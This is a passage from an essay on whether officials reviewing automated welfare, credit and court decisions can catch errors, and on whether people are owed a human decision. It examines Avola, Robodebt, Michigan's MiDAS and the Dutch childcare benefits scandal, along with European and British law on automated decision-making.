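Caseworkers in one Dutch city use Avola, software that applies the written rules on welfare eligibility and recommends a decision. The city emphasises in its public register of algorithms that Avola does not make decisions automatically and that a caseworker has the final say.

de Troya, Enbergs and colleagues (2026), in *Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance*, examined this arrangement with a method from safety engineering. They listed the harms to prevent, mapped who controls what, and worked out how each control might fail. Eight people took part, from the municipality, the municipal ombudsman's office and two civil society organisations. None was a caseworker, so the results are possible failures, and nobody observed them happening.

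In one scenario, a claimant's details in a government database are out of date. Avola applies the law correctly to the wrong facts, as the Australian system did in Mr D's case, and recommends a refusal. The caseworker thinks of Avola as the law in software form and sees no reason to check. The family loses a benefit it is entitled to, even though a caseworker with full discretion approved the decision.

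A participant from a civil society organisation pointed out that the register couldn't show the conditions in which caseworkers decide. They might lack the time to disagree with Avola, and they might have to justify any deviation in a report that quality assurance staff would check. This is conjecture, but requiring such reports would encourage caseworkers to agree with Avola. Skitka's volunteers did better when they had to answer for their accuracy, whereas these caseworkers would have to answer only for disagreeing and could accept a wrong recommendation with one click and no explanation.

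Requiring a supervisor's approval to override a score doesn't necessarily stop staff from using their own judgement. Lee and colleagues cite De-Arteaga's finding that child welfare screeners working under this requirement were less likely to follow a score when it was wrong.

The city would struggle to find out which of these is happening in its own offices. It didn't track error rates when it assessed Avola's effect on fundamental rights. When asked about errors, it said that they occurred but were "so marginal that no number can be attached to" them. Complaints go to the caseworker handling the case, and de Troya and colleagues warn that nobody may be combining them to look for patterns. A caseworker who felt uneasy about one refusal might have no way of knowing that colleagues had seen others like it.

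### What a reviewer would need

On this view, the conditions that matter are time, information, authority and protection for people who dissent. Staff need enough time to open the file and, if something looks odd, ring the claimant. An agency can check whether they have enough time by dividing staff hours by caseload.

Reviewers would need the claimant's own account and the facts the software used. The order in which they see information may matter too. Green cites experiments in which people worked better with an algorithm if they had to make a preliminary decision before seeing its suggestion. Reviewers would also need to find out later what happened to the people whose cases they decided, or they can't learn which of their overrides were mistakes.

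Reviewers must have the authority to change an automated result on the same terms as they accept it. An agency that wants written reasons for overrides could also ask for them for a random sample of agreements. That would keep a check on careless or prejudiced overrides without making agreement the easy choice.

Protecting dissenters from punishment can also encourage others to object. In Milgram's experiments, only 10% of volunteers continued to 450 volts after seeing two others refuse. An official who learns that a colleague objected and kept their job has some evidence that objecting is possible.

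These conditions depend on one another. Extra time helps an official see the harm more clearly, but without authority the official can't prevent it. An official with authority but no information is likely to override decisions at random or out of prejudice, and Green's evidence about poor overrides suggests this danger is real. Even good conditions can't guarantee good decisions, because they also give prejudiced officials more freedom to act on their prejudice.

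### People who refuse anyway

One objection is that some people resist whatever the conditions. Somebody refused in every version of Milgram's experiment in the table, including three of the 40 volunteers in the version where they didn't have to press the switch themselves. Other people go along with terrible things even when they could easily decline.

The historian Christopher Browning describes such a case in *Ordinary Men* (1992). In July 1942 the commander of a German reserve police battalion told about 500 men that they were to shoot the Jewish women, children and old people of Józefów, a Polish town. He then offered to excuse any of the older men who didn't feel up to it. About a dozen stepped forward. Browning estimates that between a tenth and a fifth of the men assigned to the shooting avoided it or gave up during the day, and they suffered little for it. The case counts against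 Bauman's argument, because the killers stood next to their victims, and also against the idea that permission to refuse is enough. Historians still argue about whether conformity or antisemitism better explains why most of the men took part.

Working conditions change how many people act on their conscience, though they don't let organisations switch it on and off. The range from 10% to 93% in the table is evidence that the change can be very large. Conditions also affect what a refusal achieves. The shocks stopped when one of Milgram's volunteers refused, but a manager can pass a file to another clerk if the first won't process it. Some of the staff who objected to Robodebt saw the scheme continue anyway. If software sends the letters by itself, staff may have nothing to refuse.

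When nobody stops a wrongful decision, it therefore matters whether the people involved lacked conscience or power. The assessors who use the Australian aged care tool can't change its results, so the results would be the same however much they cared. To call something a failure of conscience, an investigator would need to show that the person knew about the harm, or chose not to look, and could have done something about it without too great a personal sacrifice. The policemen at Józefów meet that standard. An official who knows that a decision is wrong but can't change it may still be able to do something smaller, such as leaving a note on the file or telling the claimant how to appeal. Whether the official does so is some evidence of conscience.

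Mr D's case is less clear. The department as a whole had the information and the power to put things right, but the officials who answered the family's complaints may not have been able to reopen the case. If they couldn't, they failed at most to press someone who could.

An agency could test the two explanations with an experiment. It could let half of its teams override the software without filing a special report, keep everything else the same, and ask all the staff anonymously which decisions they thought were wrong. If the teams with more freedom corrected more wrong decisions and changed few right ones, a lack of power had been stopping them. If they still approved decisions that they privately called wrong, the problem would look more like conscience, or fear of something other than the report. The trial would have to last for months, because people who have been unable to change anything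 for years may have stopped looking for mistakes, as Lipsky's account suggests, and could take a while to start again.

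## The case that people are owed a human decision even if it is no safer

Suppose the agency ran such a trial and found that its software made fewer mistakes alone than with any of its teams. Many people would still object to letting software decide who goes to prison or loses a home, and some legal scholars agree with them. On this view, the state can owe someone a human decision, just as it owes them a reason, whether or not the human decision is more accurate.

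Defending human judgement on the grounds of accuracy is also risky. Brennan-Marquez and Henderson (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence and Role-Reversible Judgment*, accept that people catch some disastrous errors that machines miss, but expect this defence to "wear thin as technology evolves". GPT-5's perfect score in the accident case suggests they had reason to worry.

Preferring people to a more accurate machine can cause harm. Aziz Huq (2020), in *A Right to a Human Decision*, gives the example of Flint, Michigan, where lead had contaminated the water. The city used a machine-learning tool to predict which houses had dangerous pipes, but dropped it in 2018 under pressure from residents. According to a report in *The Atlantic*, roughly 70% of the houses that crews checked in 2017 needed new pipes, compared with about 15% in 2018. Having a person choose where to dig did not help families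 whose lead pipes were missed. Anyone who thinks people are owed a human decision therefore has to explain why a decision about a prison sentence is different from one about where to dig.

### Dignity and responsibility

In a 2018 essay for the seventieth anniversary of the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, Human Rights Watch conceded that a well-trained algorithm might pass more "rational" sentences than a hungry, angry or prejudiced judge. But it argued that it still "offends human dignity to absolve the judge from responsibility" for taking away years of someone's liberty. Its first reason is that people can hardly ever enforce their rights if nobody can be held accountable. This is partly an argument about outcomes, because a right that nobody can enforce doesn't protect anyone. Its second reason is that a fair judgment includes truly hearing the accused, with compassion and the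 experience of having lived a human life.

If a court somehow knew that its judges wrongly detain 10 of every 1,000 defendants before trial, and that a program would wrongly detain 5, keeping the judges for the sake of dignity would mean wrongly detaining five more people in every thousand. It's hard to believe that those five would feel more respected because a person had made the mistake.

The argument for a human decision is stronger when the decision is a punishment. The philosopher Joel Feinberg argued in 1965 that punishment, unlike a parking fine, expresses a community's condemnation. This would explain why few people feel that a speed camera insults their dignity. A court that sends someone to prison for ten years also condemns what he did, and a program can't condemn anybody. So a judge would have to pass the sentence, but could still consult a program about its length.

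Huq doubts that dignity favours human decisions at all. He cites a survey that found US Supreme Court justices using the word in five different senses. He points out that in a busy welfare office or criminal court, a powerful stranger may go through a person's failings in public, rank them in a few minutes, and perhaps take a dislike to them. Users of Woebot, an automated therapist, found it easier to talk to because they didn't feel judged. Weizenbaum's secretary wanted him out of the room while she typed to ELIZA, perhaps for the same reason.

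This is a good answer to the claim that people feel more respected when a human decides, but a weaker one to the point about responsibility, since a claimant may prefer the privacy of an online form and still want somebody to be accountable for the refusal.

### A judge who could stand in the defendant's place

Brennan-Marquez and Henderson argue from equality between citizens. They think that in a democracy, the people who make decisions should be subject to the same kind of decisions themselves, which they call role-reversibility. A juror who votes to convict a man of theft could one day face the same charge, and this gives the juror's judgement a "there but for the grace of god" quality. Brennan-Marquez and Henderson don't claim that juries came about for this reason, but they think it is among the best reasons to keep them. A program can't go to prison, so a program that judged defendants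 could never be in their position.

Even if a program convicted half as many innocent people as juries do, Brennan-Marquez and Henderson would keep some decisions in human hands. An innocent defendant would presumably prefer the program. Brennan-Marquez and Henderson could reply that a defendant's preference doesn't make a conviction legitimate, just as a country that a wise foreign power runs very well is still not governing itself. Whether keeping human juries justifies the extra wrongful convictions depends on how much self-government matters compared with years of an innocent person's life, and their theory doesn't include a way to weigh the two.

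Another difficulty is that many roles are reversible only in theory. A judge with a secure salary is very unlikely to need emergency housing. The argument therefore supports juries, or perhaps panels that include former benefit claimants, more strongly than it supports the officials who make most decisions now.

Ebrahimi Afrouzi (2023) replies in *Role-Reversible Judgments and Related Democratic Objections to AI Judges* that role-reversibility matters because of the ends it serves, and that a system with AI judges might achieve those ends in other ways. For instance, if the aim is to stop powerful people from imposing on others what they would never accept themselves, it may be enough that the legislators who approve the program could also be judged by it.

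A later article, *Role-Reversibility, AI, and Equitable Justice* (Henderson and Brennan-Marquez, 2023), adds that role-reversibility makes mercy easier, that a humane legal system needs mercy, and that nobody could automate it even in principle. An engineer could write a program that shortened one prison sentence in twenty, but it would be odd to call the program merciful. Huq objects that mercy is discretionary, so nobody is entitled to it and it can't be the basis of a right. That seems too quick, because a prisoner with no right to a pardon can still reasonably want to live in a country where somebody is able to grant one.

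### Being heard

Cary Coglianese, a professor of law and political science at the University of Pennsylvania, is enthusiastic about automation but thinks it could leave out something important. In *Administrative Law in the Automated State* (2021), he expects well-run software to make fairer and more consistent decisions than officials. He cites a 2011 study of disability claims at one office of the US Social Security Administration. Among the office's fifteen most active judges, one approved fewer than 10% of claims and another over 90%. Unless those judges had very different kinds of case, some claimants had almost no chance of winning even though a human heard their claim.

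American courts mainly use a test from *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976) to decide how much procedure the government owes someone. They weigh what the person stands to lose, how far an extra procedure would reduce errors, and what it would cost the government. Software that is cheaper and more accurate than a human official would pass easily. Coglianese thinks this shows a gap in the test, because it leaves out listening and concern, and people value a hearing for more than its effect on the result.

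A 1990 experiment by Allan Lind, Ruth Kanfer and Christopher Earley supports him. Some students could give their opinion before the experimenter set them a work target, some only afterwards, when it made no difference, and some not at all. Those who gave an opinion beforehand thought the procedure fairest, but even those who gave one too late thought it fairer than those who couldn't give one did.

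Coglianese proposes a right to human empathy rather than a right to a human decision. Human decisions aren't always empathic, he points out, and a right to them would make the public accept all the flaws of human judgement to keep one of its virtues. Under his proposal, software would decide the disability claim, and the agency would also have to provide a person to listen, explain and help. Automation might even free up the resources for this. Coglianese quotes a report which found that US federal employees spend on average only 2% of their time communicating with customers and others outside their agencies.

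In the disability example, this proposal would give claimants the more accurate decision and somebody to talk to, but its appeal depends heavily on what the listener can do. Mr D's family had plenty of contact with officials, and kinder officials would have been little comfort if they still said that nobody could review the decision. If the listener can change the decision, the proposal becomes human review, and the listener may overturn more correct decisions than wrong ones. An agency could compromise by letting the listener correct the facts and having the software decide again. That would have helped Mr D, whose record lacked one fact, but it wouldn't help someone whose record is accurate and who is harmed by a cruel rule.

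### Huq's alternative

Huq argues that a right to a human decision only makes sense as a right to have a person involved after the software has classified someone. Every automated decision already involves people, because they design the program, choose the data it learns from and look after the computers.

Catherine Taylor's case seems to call most clearly for a human decision. Huq takes her story from the data scientist Cathy O'Neil. Taylor, who lived in Arkansas, applied for federal housing assistance and failed an automated background check that had flagged her in error. The mistake came to light only because "one conscientious human being" looked into it, which is how defenders hope human review will work.

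Huq replies that a right applies to everybody, so we have to count all its effects. Suppose that only people the software has refused can appeal. Some will be Catherine Taylors, refused by mistake. Others, whom he calls Elizabeth Taylors, will have a good story even though the software refused them correctly. The reviewer can't always tell them apart, and the people who appeal may be those with more money or education rather than those with the best claims. Huq calls review that does more harm than good "undue process".

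His evidence comes mostly from criminal justice. In 2005 the US Supreme Court ruled that judges no longer had to follow the federal sentencing guidelines, which worked much like a simple algorithm. Differences between judges' sentences then increased sharply, nearly doubling in some places, and some studies found wider racial disparities. Other studies found that when probation officers overrode a risk assessment tool, their changes made its predictions less accurate overall.

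So Huq would replace the right to a human decision with a "right to a well-calibrated machine decision". Huq uses "well-calibrated" more broadly than statisticians, who call a risk score calibrated if, for example, about 30% of the people it gives a 30% risk go on to do what it predicts. Under Huq's right, the agency must not rely on flawed data, the tool must perform as well as others in its field, and its use must respect due process, privacy and equality. Taylor could then complain that the agency used a background check that mistakes one person for another, and if she won, the agency would have to fix it for everyone.

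This is probably a better remedy for people who never appeal, but it is a worse one for Taylor, who needs somewhere to live this month and would have to show that the whole system is defective. She would also need judges to hear her case, though they would examine the system's record rather than decide again who gets a house. The studies of overrides mostly concern predictions, where the reviewer seldom has much information beyond what the formula uses. Taylor's case depended on a fact that anyone could check, so a reviewer with time to check it would be less likely to make things worse.

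The deeper disagreement is about what a right is for. Huq writes that we should worry about the overall mix of wrongful decisions rather than one person's case. Someone else may believe that Taylor is owed an answer even if answering people like her slightly raises the total number of errors. That person won't accept Huq's starting point, and accuracy figures won't change their mind.

Huq also sets limits that critics of his title may overlook. He would keep machines out of decisions that involve ethical judgement, and out of those where nobody can measure what the agency wants to know. Solove and Matsumi (2024) develop the second point, arguing that automation favours facts that are easy to count and that this changes the nature of the decision. A claim of greater accuracy means little until someone has said what the decision is about. For example, a program might predict very accurately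 whether a disability judge would approve a claim without assessing whether the claimant can work.

Huq wrote in 2020 that he saw no prospect of machines making ethical decisions in the foreseeable future. Language models now discuss ethical dilemmas fluently, and some people will think this has changed. The arguments from responsibility and equality don't depend on what machines can do, which is their main advantage over Huq's.

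### Whether a compassionate-sounding machine would be enough

Coglianese assumes that people will go on being better at empathy. Recent experiments make this less certain, at least for empathy in writing.

Dariya Ovsyannikova, Victoria Oldemburgo de Mello and Michael Inzlicht (2025) had 556 people read short accounts of good and bad personal experiences, each with replies from a human and from a language model. The readers rated the model's replies as more compassionate, even when the human replies came from trained crisis-line workers, and even when the readers knew which replies came from the model.

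In nine studies with 6,282 participants, Matan Rubin and colleagues (2025) found that people's opinion of a reply depended heavily on who they thought had written it. Participants described something emotional from their own lives and received a reply written by a language model. Those who were told that a person had written it found it more empathic and supportive. The difference came mainly from replies that expressed shared feeling or care, and it shrank when people suspected that the supposed human had used AI. One likely reason for the contrast with the first set of experiments is that participants in that set were judging replies to strangers, and people can admire a kind reply to somebody else without needing its author to mean it.

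Joshua Wenger, Daryl Cameron and Inzlicht (2026) then let people choose whether to receive empathy from a human or an AI. People tended to choose the human, although they rated the AI's replies higher. None of these experiments involved an official with power over the person's income or liberty, so they are only indirect evidence about government.

Research on courts is more directly relevant. In *AI Can Assist Human Judges, But It Can't Replace Them (Yet)*, Lat mentions a "human-AI fairness gap", people's tendency to see human judges as fairer than AI ones. Benjamin Chen, Alexander Stremitzer and Kevin Tobia (2022), whose experiments gave the gap its name, found that it narrowed when the AI judge held a hearing and gave interpretable decisions. The gap also seemed to come more from doubts about the AI's accuracy and thoroughness than from doubts about its understanding of the person in front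 of it. If so, some of the public's preference for human judges could fade as machines prove more accurate.

Whether software that sounds warm is enough depends on why people are owed a human decision. If the aim is for claimants to feel heard, software may achieve much of it, especially when the office is closed. But people who know it is software will probably value it less, and the EU AI Act generally requires companies to build chatbots so that people know they are dealing with one. An agency that hid this would be deceiving people it has power over. For Brennan-Marquez and Henderson, the tone of a decision letter is irrelevant because the software that wrote it still can't stand trial. A warm tone doesn't answer Human Rights Watch's objection either. A sympathetic refusal with nobody responsible for it may even be worse than a curt one, if it makes people less likely to appeal.

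### What the law requires

European law comes closest to a right to a human decision. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people a right "not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing" if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects. The right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract, the person has explicitly consented to it, or a law authorises it with suitable safeguards. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person can still demand human intervention, give their point of view and contest the result. Under guidance from the EU's data protection authorities, token human involvement is not enough. The reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the decision, and should consider all the relevant data.

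A lender might try to avoid Article 22 by having an employee approve whatever a credit score indicates. The Court of Justice made this harder in December 2023, in a case about a loan that a lender refused after SCHUFA, a German credit agency, gave the applicant a poor score. SCHUFA argued that it only produced scores and that lenders made the decisions. The court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it, but didn't say how much reliance that requires. It reasoned that people would otherwise lose protection, because the lender often can't explain a score that another company calculated. The court also read Article 22 as a prohibition in principle, which applies even if nobody invokes it.

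In November 2025 the European Commission proposed loosening Article 22 as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to EU digital law. Under the proposal, a company could treat an automated decision as necessary for a contract even if a person could have made it. AK Europa (2026), the Brussels office of the Austrian Chamber of Labour, objected that the Commission wanted to move away from the general ban. Member states dropped the change from their first compromise draft, according to *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) by EDRi, a network of digital rights groups. White's *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* reported that member states agreed their negotiating position in October 2026, but that the European Parliament had not yet settled its own. Article 22 therefore remains in force unchanged.

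Britain has already loosened its version. Since February 2026, the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* has generally allowed organisations to make significant decisions by software alone if they tell the people affected, let them comment on the decision and contest it, and let them get a human to intervene. The old restrictions now apply mainly to decisions that use sensitive data, such as information about health or ethnicity.

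The Act treats a decision as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in it. Draft guidance in the ICO's *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026) sets a fairly high standard for this. In every case, a trained person with authority to change the decision must consider the relevant data before it takes effect. Spot checks, designing the system and typing in the data don't count. A personnel manager who looks at the clocking-in records before warning an employee about lateness meets the standard.

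The same Act sets a much lower standard of human involvement for the intelligence services. A decision is entirely automated only if the process lacks "an opportunity for a human being to accept, reject or influence the decision". A decision would apparently fall outside that definition if an analyst could have intervened but never looked at it.

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires companies to build high-risk systems so that the people overseeing them can understand their limits, interpret their output, override them and stop them. These include many systems for credit scoring, recruitment, public benefits and courts. Overseers must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, though Green's evidence that the bias persists after training suggests that awareness won't achieve much. Another article requires organisations that use these systems to choose overseers with the necessary competence,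 training and authority. The Act doesn't require a person to review every decision, but two people must normally confirm a match from remote biometric identification before anyone acts on it. The EU's Platform Work Directive is stricter about closing a worker's account, because a human must make that decision.

These AI Act duties are not yet in force. The EU adopted a separate omnibus on AI in summer 2026, after the Council gave its final approval (EUbusiness, *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence*, 2026). The omnibus postponed the duties to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed above and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

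| Law | What counts as human involvement | When |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 22 | A person with the authority and competence to change the decision, who considers the relevant data | Before the decision, or afterwards on request under the contract and consent exceptions |
| UK Act, general rules | "Meaningful" involvement, which the ICO's draft takes to mean trained, authorised review of each case | Before the decision takes effect, or afterwards on request |
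| UK Act, intelligence services | An opportunity to accept, reject or influence the decision | During the decision-making process |
| EU AI Act, Article 14 | People who can understand, override and stop the system | While the system is in use, usually without review of each case |

A cancellation like Mr D's could fall outside some of these rules because the software was so simple. The GDPR would probably cover it, since a program ended his right to stay without anyone looking at the case. But the ICO's draft guidance says that software doesn't make a decision when it applies a simple rule that people set in advance, such as which payment cards a shop accepts. Under the EU AI Act, software that only follows rules written by people generally doesn't count as AI, so Article 14 might not apply.

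## Welfare: whether staff noticed wrongful automated decisions and could stop them

The software behind Robodebt, the Australian welfare debt scheme, was about as simple as the program that cancelled Mr D's visa. Its main step was to divide a year's wages by 26. Between 2015 and 2019, the government used it to claim unlawful debts from about 433,000 people. Many officials worked on those cases and might have noticed the problem and objected. Inquiries into Robodebt and three other benefit systems have since revealed a good deal about who did notice and what they could do about it.

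### Robodebt

Australians on unemployment or student benefits report their earnings every fortnight, and each payment depends on that fortnight's earnings. The tax office's records gave yearly totals. Robodebt's software spread each total evenly over the year, which officials called income averaging, and compared the result with what the person had reported.

Suppose a benefit pays $500 a fortnight, less 50 cents for every dollar earned above $100. Anna is out of work for the first 13 fortnights of the tax year and correctly receives the full $500 each time. Then she finds a job at $1,600 a fortnight and stops claiming. She earns $20,800 that year, which the software averages to $800 a fortnight. Someone earning $800 would get only $150, so the software calculates that the government overpaid Anna by $350 in each of the 13 fortnights. She gets a demand for $4,550, although she owes nothing.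 Averaging is reliable only for people with steady pay, who seldom need these benefits.

Officials at Centrelink, the agency that pays the benefits, used to investigate about 20,000 mismatches a year. They could ask an employer for payslips, and sometimes averaged incomes, mostly as a fallback. From 2016 the department sent out as many as 20,000 letters a week and left each person to prove the average wrong, often with payslips from a job they had left years earlier. If they couldn't, or never saw the letter, the debt stood. The department had removed the official who checked the facts, but kept those who answered the phones and those who reviewed a debt when somebody complained.

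Some staff saw the problem quickly. In February 2017, Colleen Taylor, a Centrelink compliance officer, emailed the head of the department, Kathryn Campbell, to explain what was going wrong. Taylor's view was that "we should not be the ones stealing from our customers". The quotation appears in the Department of Social Services' *Robodebt saga shows need for frank and fearless public service*, a newspaper article by a minister in the government that later set up a royal commission into the scheme. The averaging continued for more than two and a half years after Taylor's email.

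Two other employees gave evidence to the royal commission in March 2023, according to InDaily's *Centrelink robodebt decisions ‘bizarre, magical’* (2023). Luke Baker had worked as a review officer, checking debts. He said the debt team used to explain how it had reached a figure, but Robodebt cases came without an explanation. Nobody trained staff to review averaged debts. Whenever he and his colleagues raised concerns, managers told them the system was working as intended. The other witness, whom the commission called Ms Smith, had worked at Centrelink for more than 20 years. After helping several distressed customers, she reported her worries to management. The department formally cautioned her and stopped her from serving customers with debt problems.

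Smith's evidence supports the idea that feeling helps people notice what matters, since she became concerned after meeting people who had received the demands. Baker's supports it less clearly. He described frustration and grief among staff, but also debts that defied common sense, which a reviewer with no feelings could have spotted. The testimony does not show what proportion of staff noticed wrongful debts, because a royal commission hears mainly from people who have something to report. Staff union officials told the commission that morale was low and that many employees were absent or leaving. This may have been partly a reaction to the scheme, but resigning in protest would not have spared anyone a debt.

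People outside the department had more power, but at first they didn't stop the scheme either. The Commonwealth Ombudsman's office investigated in 2017. Richard Glenn, then acting Ombudsman, told the commission that his team doubted the scheme was lawful but couldn't reach a firm view, so he didn't refer the question to the appeals tribunal. The department had withheld documents that raised those doubts. In the same year Terry Carney, a member of that tribunal, ruled in several cases that an average didn't prove a debt. The department accepted those rulings without appealing, so no court considered the point, and the tribunal didn't publish them. Human review protected the people whose cases reached Carney, but no one else. It may even have helped the scheme survive, because the people most likely to fight it in court were having their debts cancelled one at a time.

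The averaging ended only after a lawsuit. Victoria Legal Aid represented Deanna Amato, whose tax refund the government had taken to pay off a debt based on averaging. In November 2019 the government conceded in the Federal Court that the debt was invalid.

Catherine Holmes, the judge who led the royal commission, reported in July 2023 that Robodebt was "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal". The commission heard from two mothers whose sons had killed themselves while facing debts. It also found that lawyers at the Department of Social Services had advised in 2014, before the scheme began, that averaging of this kind would need a change in the law. Senior officials therefore had information that Taylor and Baker lacked, and the authority to act on it. In 2024 the Public Service Commission found that twelve current and former officials, including two former heads of department,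 had breached the public service code of conduct. The view that working conditions decide whether conscience has any effect fits the front-line staff very well but their superiors less well, although officials who tell a minister that a budget saving is illegal also take a risk.

Smith and Taylor objected that the scheme was hurting people and taking money from them that they didn't owe, but the government backed down because of a legal argument. Perhaps the staff's complaints would have achieved more if they had reached somebody who could test them in court. Holmes recommended that the agency consult front-line staff when it designs new programmes and give them better ways to report problems.

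*Robodebt whistleblower alleges workplace mistreatment* (Neilson, 2026) reports that Jeannie-Marie Blake, a compliance officer, is suing the Commonwealth in the Federal Court. Blake says that when she objected to averaging in mid-2016, her team leader told her she could carry on, ask for a transfer, or find a job outside the public service. She also says that managers checked more of her work than usual after she gave evidence to the royal commission. The Commonwealth denies that it received any concerns from her about whether the scheme was lawful. Her reported objection was that averaging was wrong for people whose casual earnings varied. That is a complaint about accuracy and fairness, so the court may have to decide whether it counts as a concern about lawfulness. If her account is true, the agency allowed her to act on her objection only by leaving the work to someone else.

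### Michigan's MiDAS

Michigan made a similar mistake with unemployment benefits, and better figures are available for it. The state began using MiDAS, its fraud detection system, in October 2013. Carr's *Case Over the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency’s Faulty Automated System Finally Settled* explains that the state's unemployment agency was short of money after the recession and that auditors had criticised it for missing overpayments.

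MiDAS compared claims with wages that employers reported every three months, and often spread those wages evenly over the quarter. Someone who earned $1,300 a week for five weeks, lost the job and claimed benefits for the other eight would appear to have earned $500 in each of the thirteen weeks, and so to have hidden wages while claiming. MiDAS then sent a questionnaire, often to an online account that the person no longer used, and treated a failure to reply as a sign of fraud. The penalty could be four times the supposed overpayment. People lost wages, tax refunds and homes, and some went bankrupt.

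The MiDAS software decided some cases entirely by itself, while in others it flagged the claim and staff had some part in what followed. The agency later reviewed both kinds, so MiDAS is a rare case with error figures for decisions made with and without people. Michigan Building Trades' *Enhanced state reviews take second look at 'false' unemployment claims* (2017) gives the result of the first review, which covered fully automated findings. The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's press release *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017) gives an interim figure for cases with staff involvement. Robert Charette reported the final figures in the magazine *IEEE Spectrum* in January 2018.

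| Who made the fraud finding | Stage of the review | Findings reviewed | Reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software alone | First review, 2016 | 22,427 | 93% (20,965) |
| Software alone | Final | 40,195 | 85% |
| Software with some staff involvement | By May 2017 | 14,454 | 47.5% (6,872) |
| Software with some staff involvement | Final | 22,589 | 44% |

The error rate was roughly half as high in cases with staff involvement, but that doesn't show that staff prevented errors, because nobody assigned cases to them at random. For example, staff may have been more likely to see a case when the claimant had answered the questionnaire, and people who answer may be more or less likely to have done something wrong. The groups also seem to have changed, since the agency put the number of cases with staff involvement at about 28,000 in May 2017, but the final count has fewer than 23,000. "Some level of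 staff involvement" could also mean anything from a proper investigation to a click.

A reversal didn't always mean that the person was innocent. After federal officials disallowed the averaging of quarterly wages, the agency reversed findings based on it unless the employer supplied weekly figures, which many employers didn't. Some of those claimants may have concealed earnings. This problem affects both groups, and no breakdown of the reversals has been published for the fully automated one.

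In 72% of the reversed cases that staff had handled, the agency reported that the original finding relied on averaged wages, so staff had accepted the same faulty calculation as the software. Excluding those, the agency reversed about 13% of the cases it had reviewed. These employees may have been diligent by the standards they had been given, because averaging was the agency's practice and nobody had told them it was wrong.

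In another 15% of the reversals, the agency reached the claimant and learned something new. In 7.5%, the information had arrived after the original decision and was already on file. So more than a fifth of these reversals came from contacting the claimant or reading what had come in. Defenders of human judgement expect a caring official to do these things, and somebody with more time might have done them at the start.

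Staff probably did some good, but they still approved thousands of wrongful findings, and a 44% reversal rate is a poor result for people accused of fraud. By the override arithmetic set out earlier, almost any review would help with software this inaccurate, because there were so few correct findings for staff to wrongly overturn.

Less is known about whether Michigan's staff objected, because no royal commission questioned them. The visible pressure came from claimants and their lawyers, who found that neither the agency nor the state could produce evidence for the accusations. The agency stopped issuing automatic fraud findings in August 2015. According to a statement in Michigan Public's *State review*, trained staff have made every finding since then and have contacted the claimant or employer when they needed more information. Reviewing a random sample of those later decisions would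 test human judgement better than the comparison in the table does.

The agency also had a financial reason not to examine its fraud findings closely. Michigan Public reported that a fund holding penalties and interest from people accused of fraud had grown from just over $3 million in 2011 to about $155 million, and that legislators had just taken $10 million of it to balance the state budget. A manager who doubted the findings would have had to challenge one of the few parts of the agency that brought in money. In January 2024 a court approved a $20 million settlement for about 3,000 people, nearly nine years after the case began.

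### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

Officials and judges did much of the harm in the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, which people often cite as a warning about algorithms. The tax authority paid parents an allowance in advance and later checked whether they were entitled to it. Parents had to pay part of the cost of childcare themselves, and if they couldn't prove they had paid their full share, the authority generally reclaimed the entire allowance for the year. A mother who received €8,000 but had receipts for only €1,500 of her €2,000 share might have to repay all €8,000.

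From 2013 the authority used a model to help decide whom to examine. The model scored applications by their risk of being incorrect and counted not having Dutch nationality as a sign of risk, which the Dutch data protection authority later found discriminatory. Employees checked the highest-scoring applications by hand, but Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) says that nobody told them why an application had scored highly. Investigators also chose some targets without the model. In 2014 they stopped the allowances of about 300 parents because they suspected the childminding agency in Eindhoven that the parents used. They did not first establish what each parent had done.

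People were therefore involved at every stage of the system that demanded full repayment. Two parliamentary committees have examined what they did. The first, in *Ongekend onrecht* ("Unprecedented Injustice", 2020), found that the authorities had violated basic principles of the rule of law. It criticised ministers who wanted to be seen to be tough on fraud, a parliament that had passed an unforgiving law, and a tax authority that treated parents as a group and ignored individual circumstances. It also criticised the administrative judges. For years, when parents appealed to the Council of State, the highest court for such cases, it ruled that the law required full repayment.

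In October 2019 the Council reversed its position and ruled that the authority could weigh a parent's interests and reclaim a smaller amount. Parliament hadn't changed the relevant law in the meantime, so on the Council's new reading, officials and judges had possessed this discretion all along. Parents had also kept telling them what repayment would do to their families. A few district judges had tried to rule more leniently, but the Council had overturned them. In 2021, after reviewing its own record, the Council acknowledged that it had kept to the strict reading for too long.

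This is a difficulty for anyone who relies on equity. Aristotle's test would have favoured the parents, since it is hard to believe Dutch legislators wanted to take €8,000 from somebody over a missing €500. But a judge also has a duty to apply the law as higher courts have interpreted it, and many judges evidently thought it would be wrong to do otherwise. They may have been following their consciences when they put legal consistency first.

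The second committee examined Dutch policy on benefit fraud more widely. In its report, *Blind voor mens en recht* ("Blind to People and Law", 2024), it blamed all three branches of the state and warned that the same thing could happen again. The political background included a public outcry in 2013, when television reporters showed that gangs had brought Bulgarians to the Netherlands to register and claim benefits. Members of parliament demanded firm action. The public's anger was also a moral emotion, prompted by a real fraud and concern for honest taxpayers, but it made life harder for parents who had nothing to do with that fraud. Haslam and Reicher argue that Milgram's volunteers did harm because they believed in the cause. That seems to explain some of the fraud investigators' behaviour better than fear of their bosses does.

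At least one official objected in writing. In March 2017, Sandra Palmen, a legal adviser at the tax authority, wrote a memo concluding that the authority had acted improperly towards the parents in Eindhoven and should compensate them. Her superiors didn't follow the advice, and the memo was not made public until 2020. A lawyer for the parents, the national ombudsman, two journalists and a couple of members of parliament eventually exposed the matter. The government resigned in January 2021, and the state has since recognised more than 40,000 parents as victims. In December 2024, Palmen became the junior minister in charge of compensating them.

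Palmen's memo resembles Taylor's email, sent a month earlier in Australia. Both writers understood the cases, and both messages reached people with the power to act. The main difference between the countries is that replacing software with officials would have solved much of the Australian problem but little of the Dutch one, because Dutch officials were already applying the harsh rule by hand.

### Australia's aged care assessment tool

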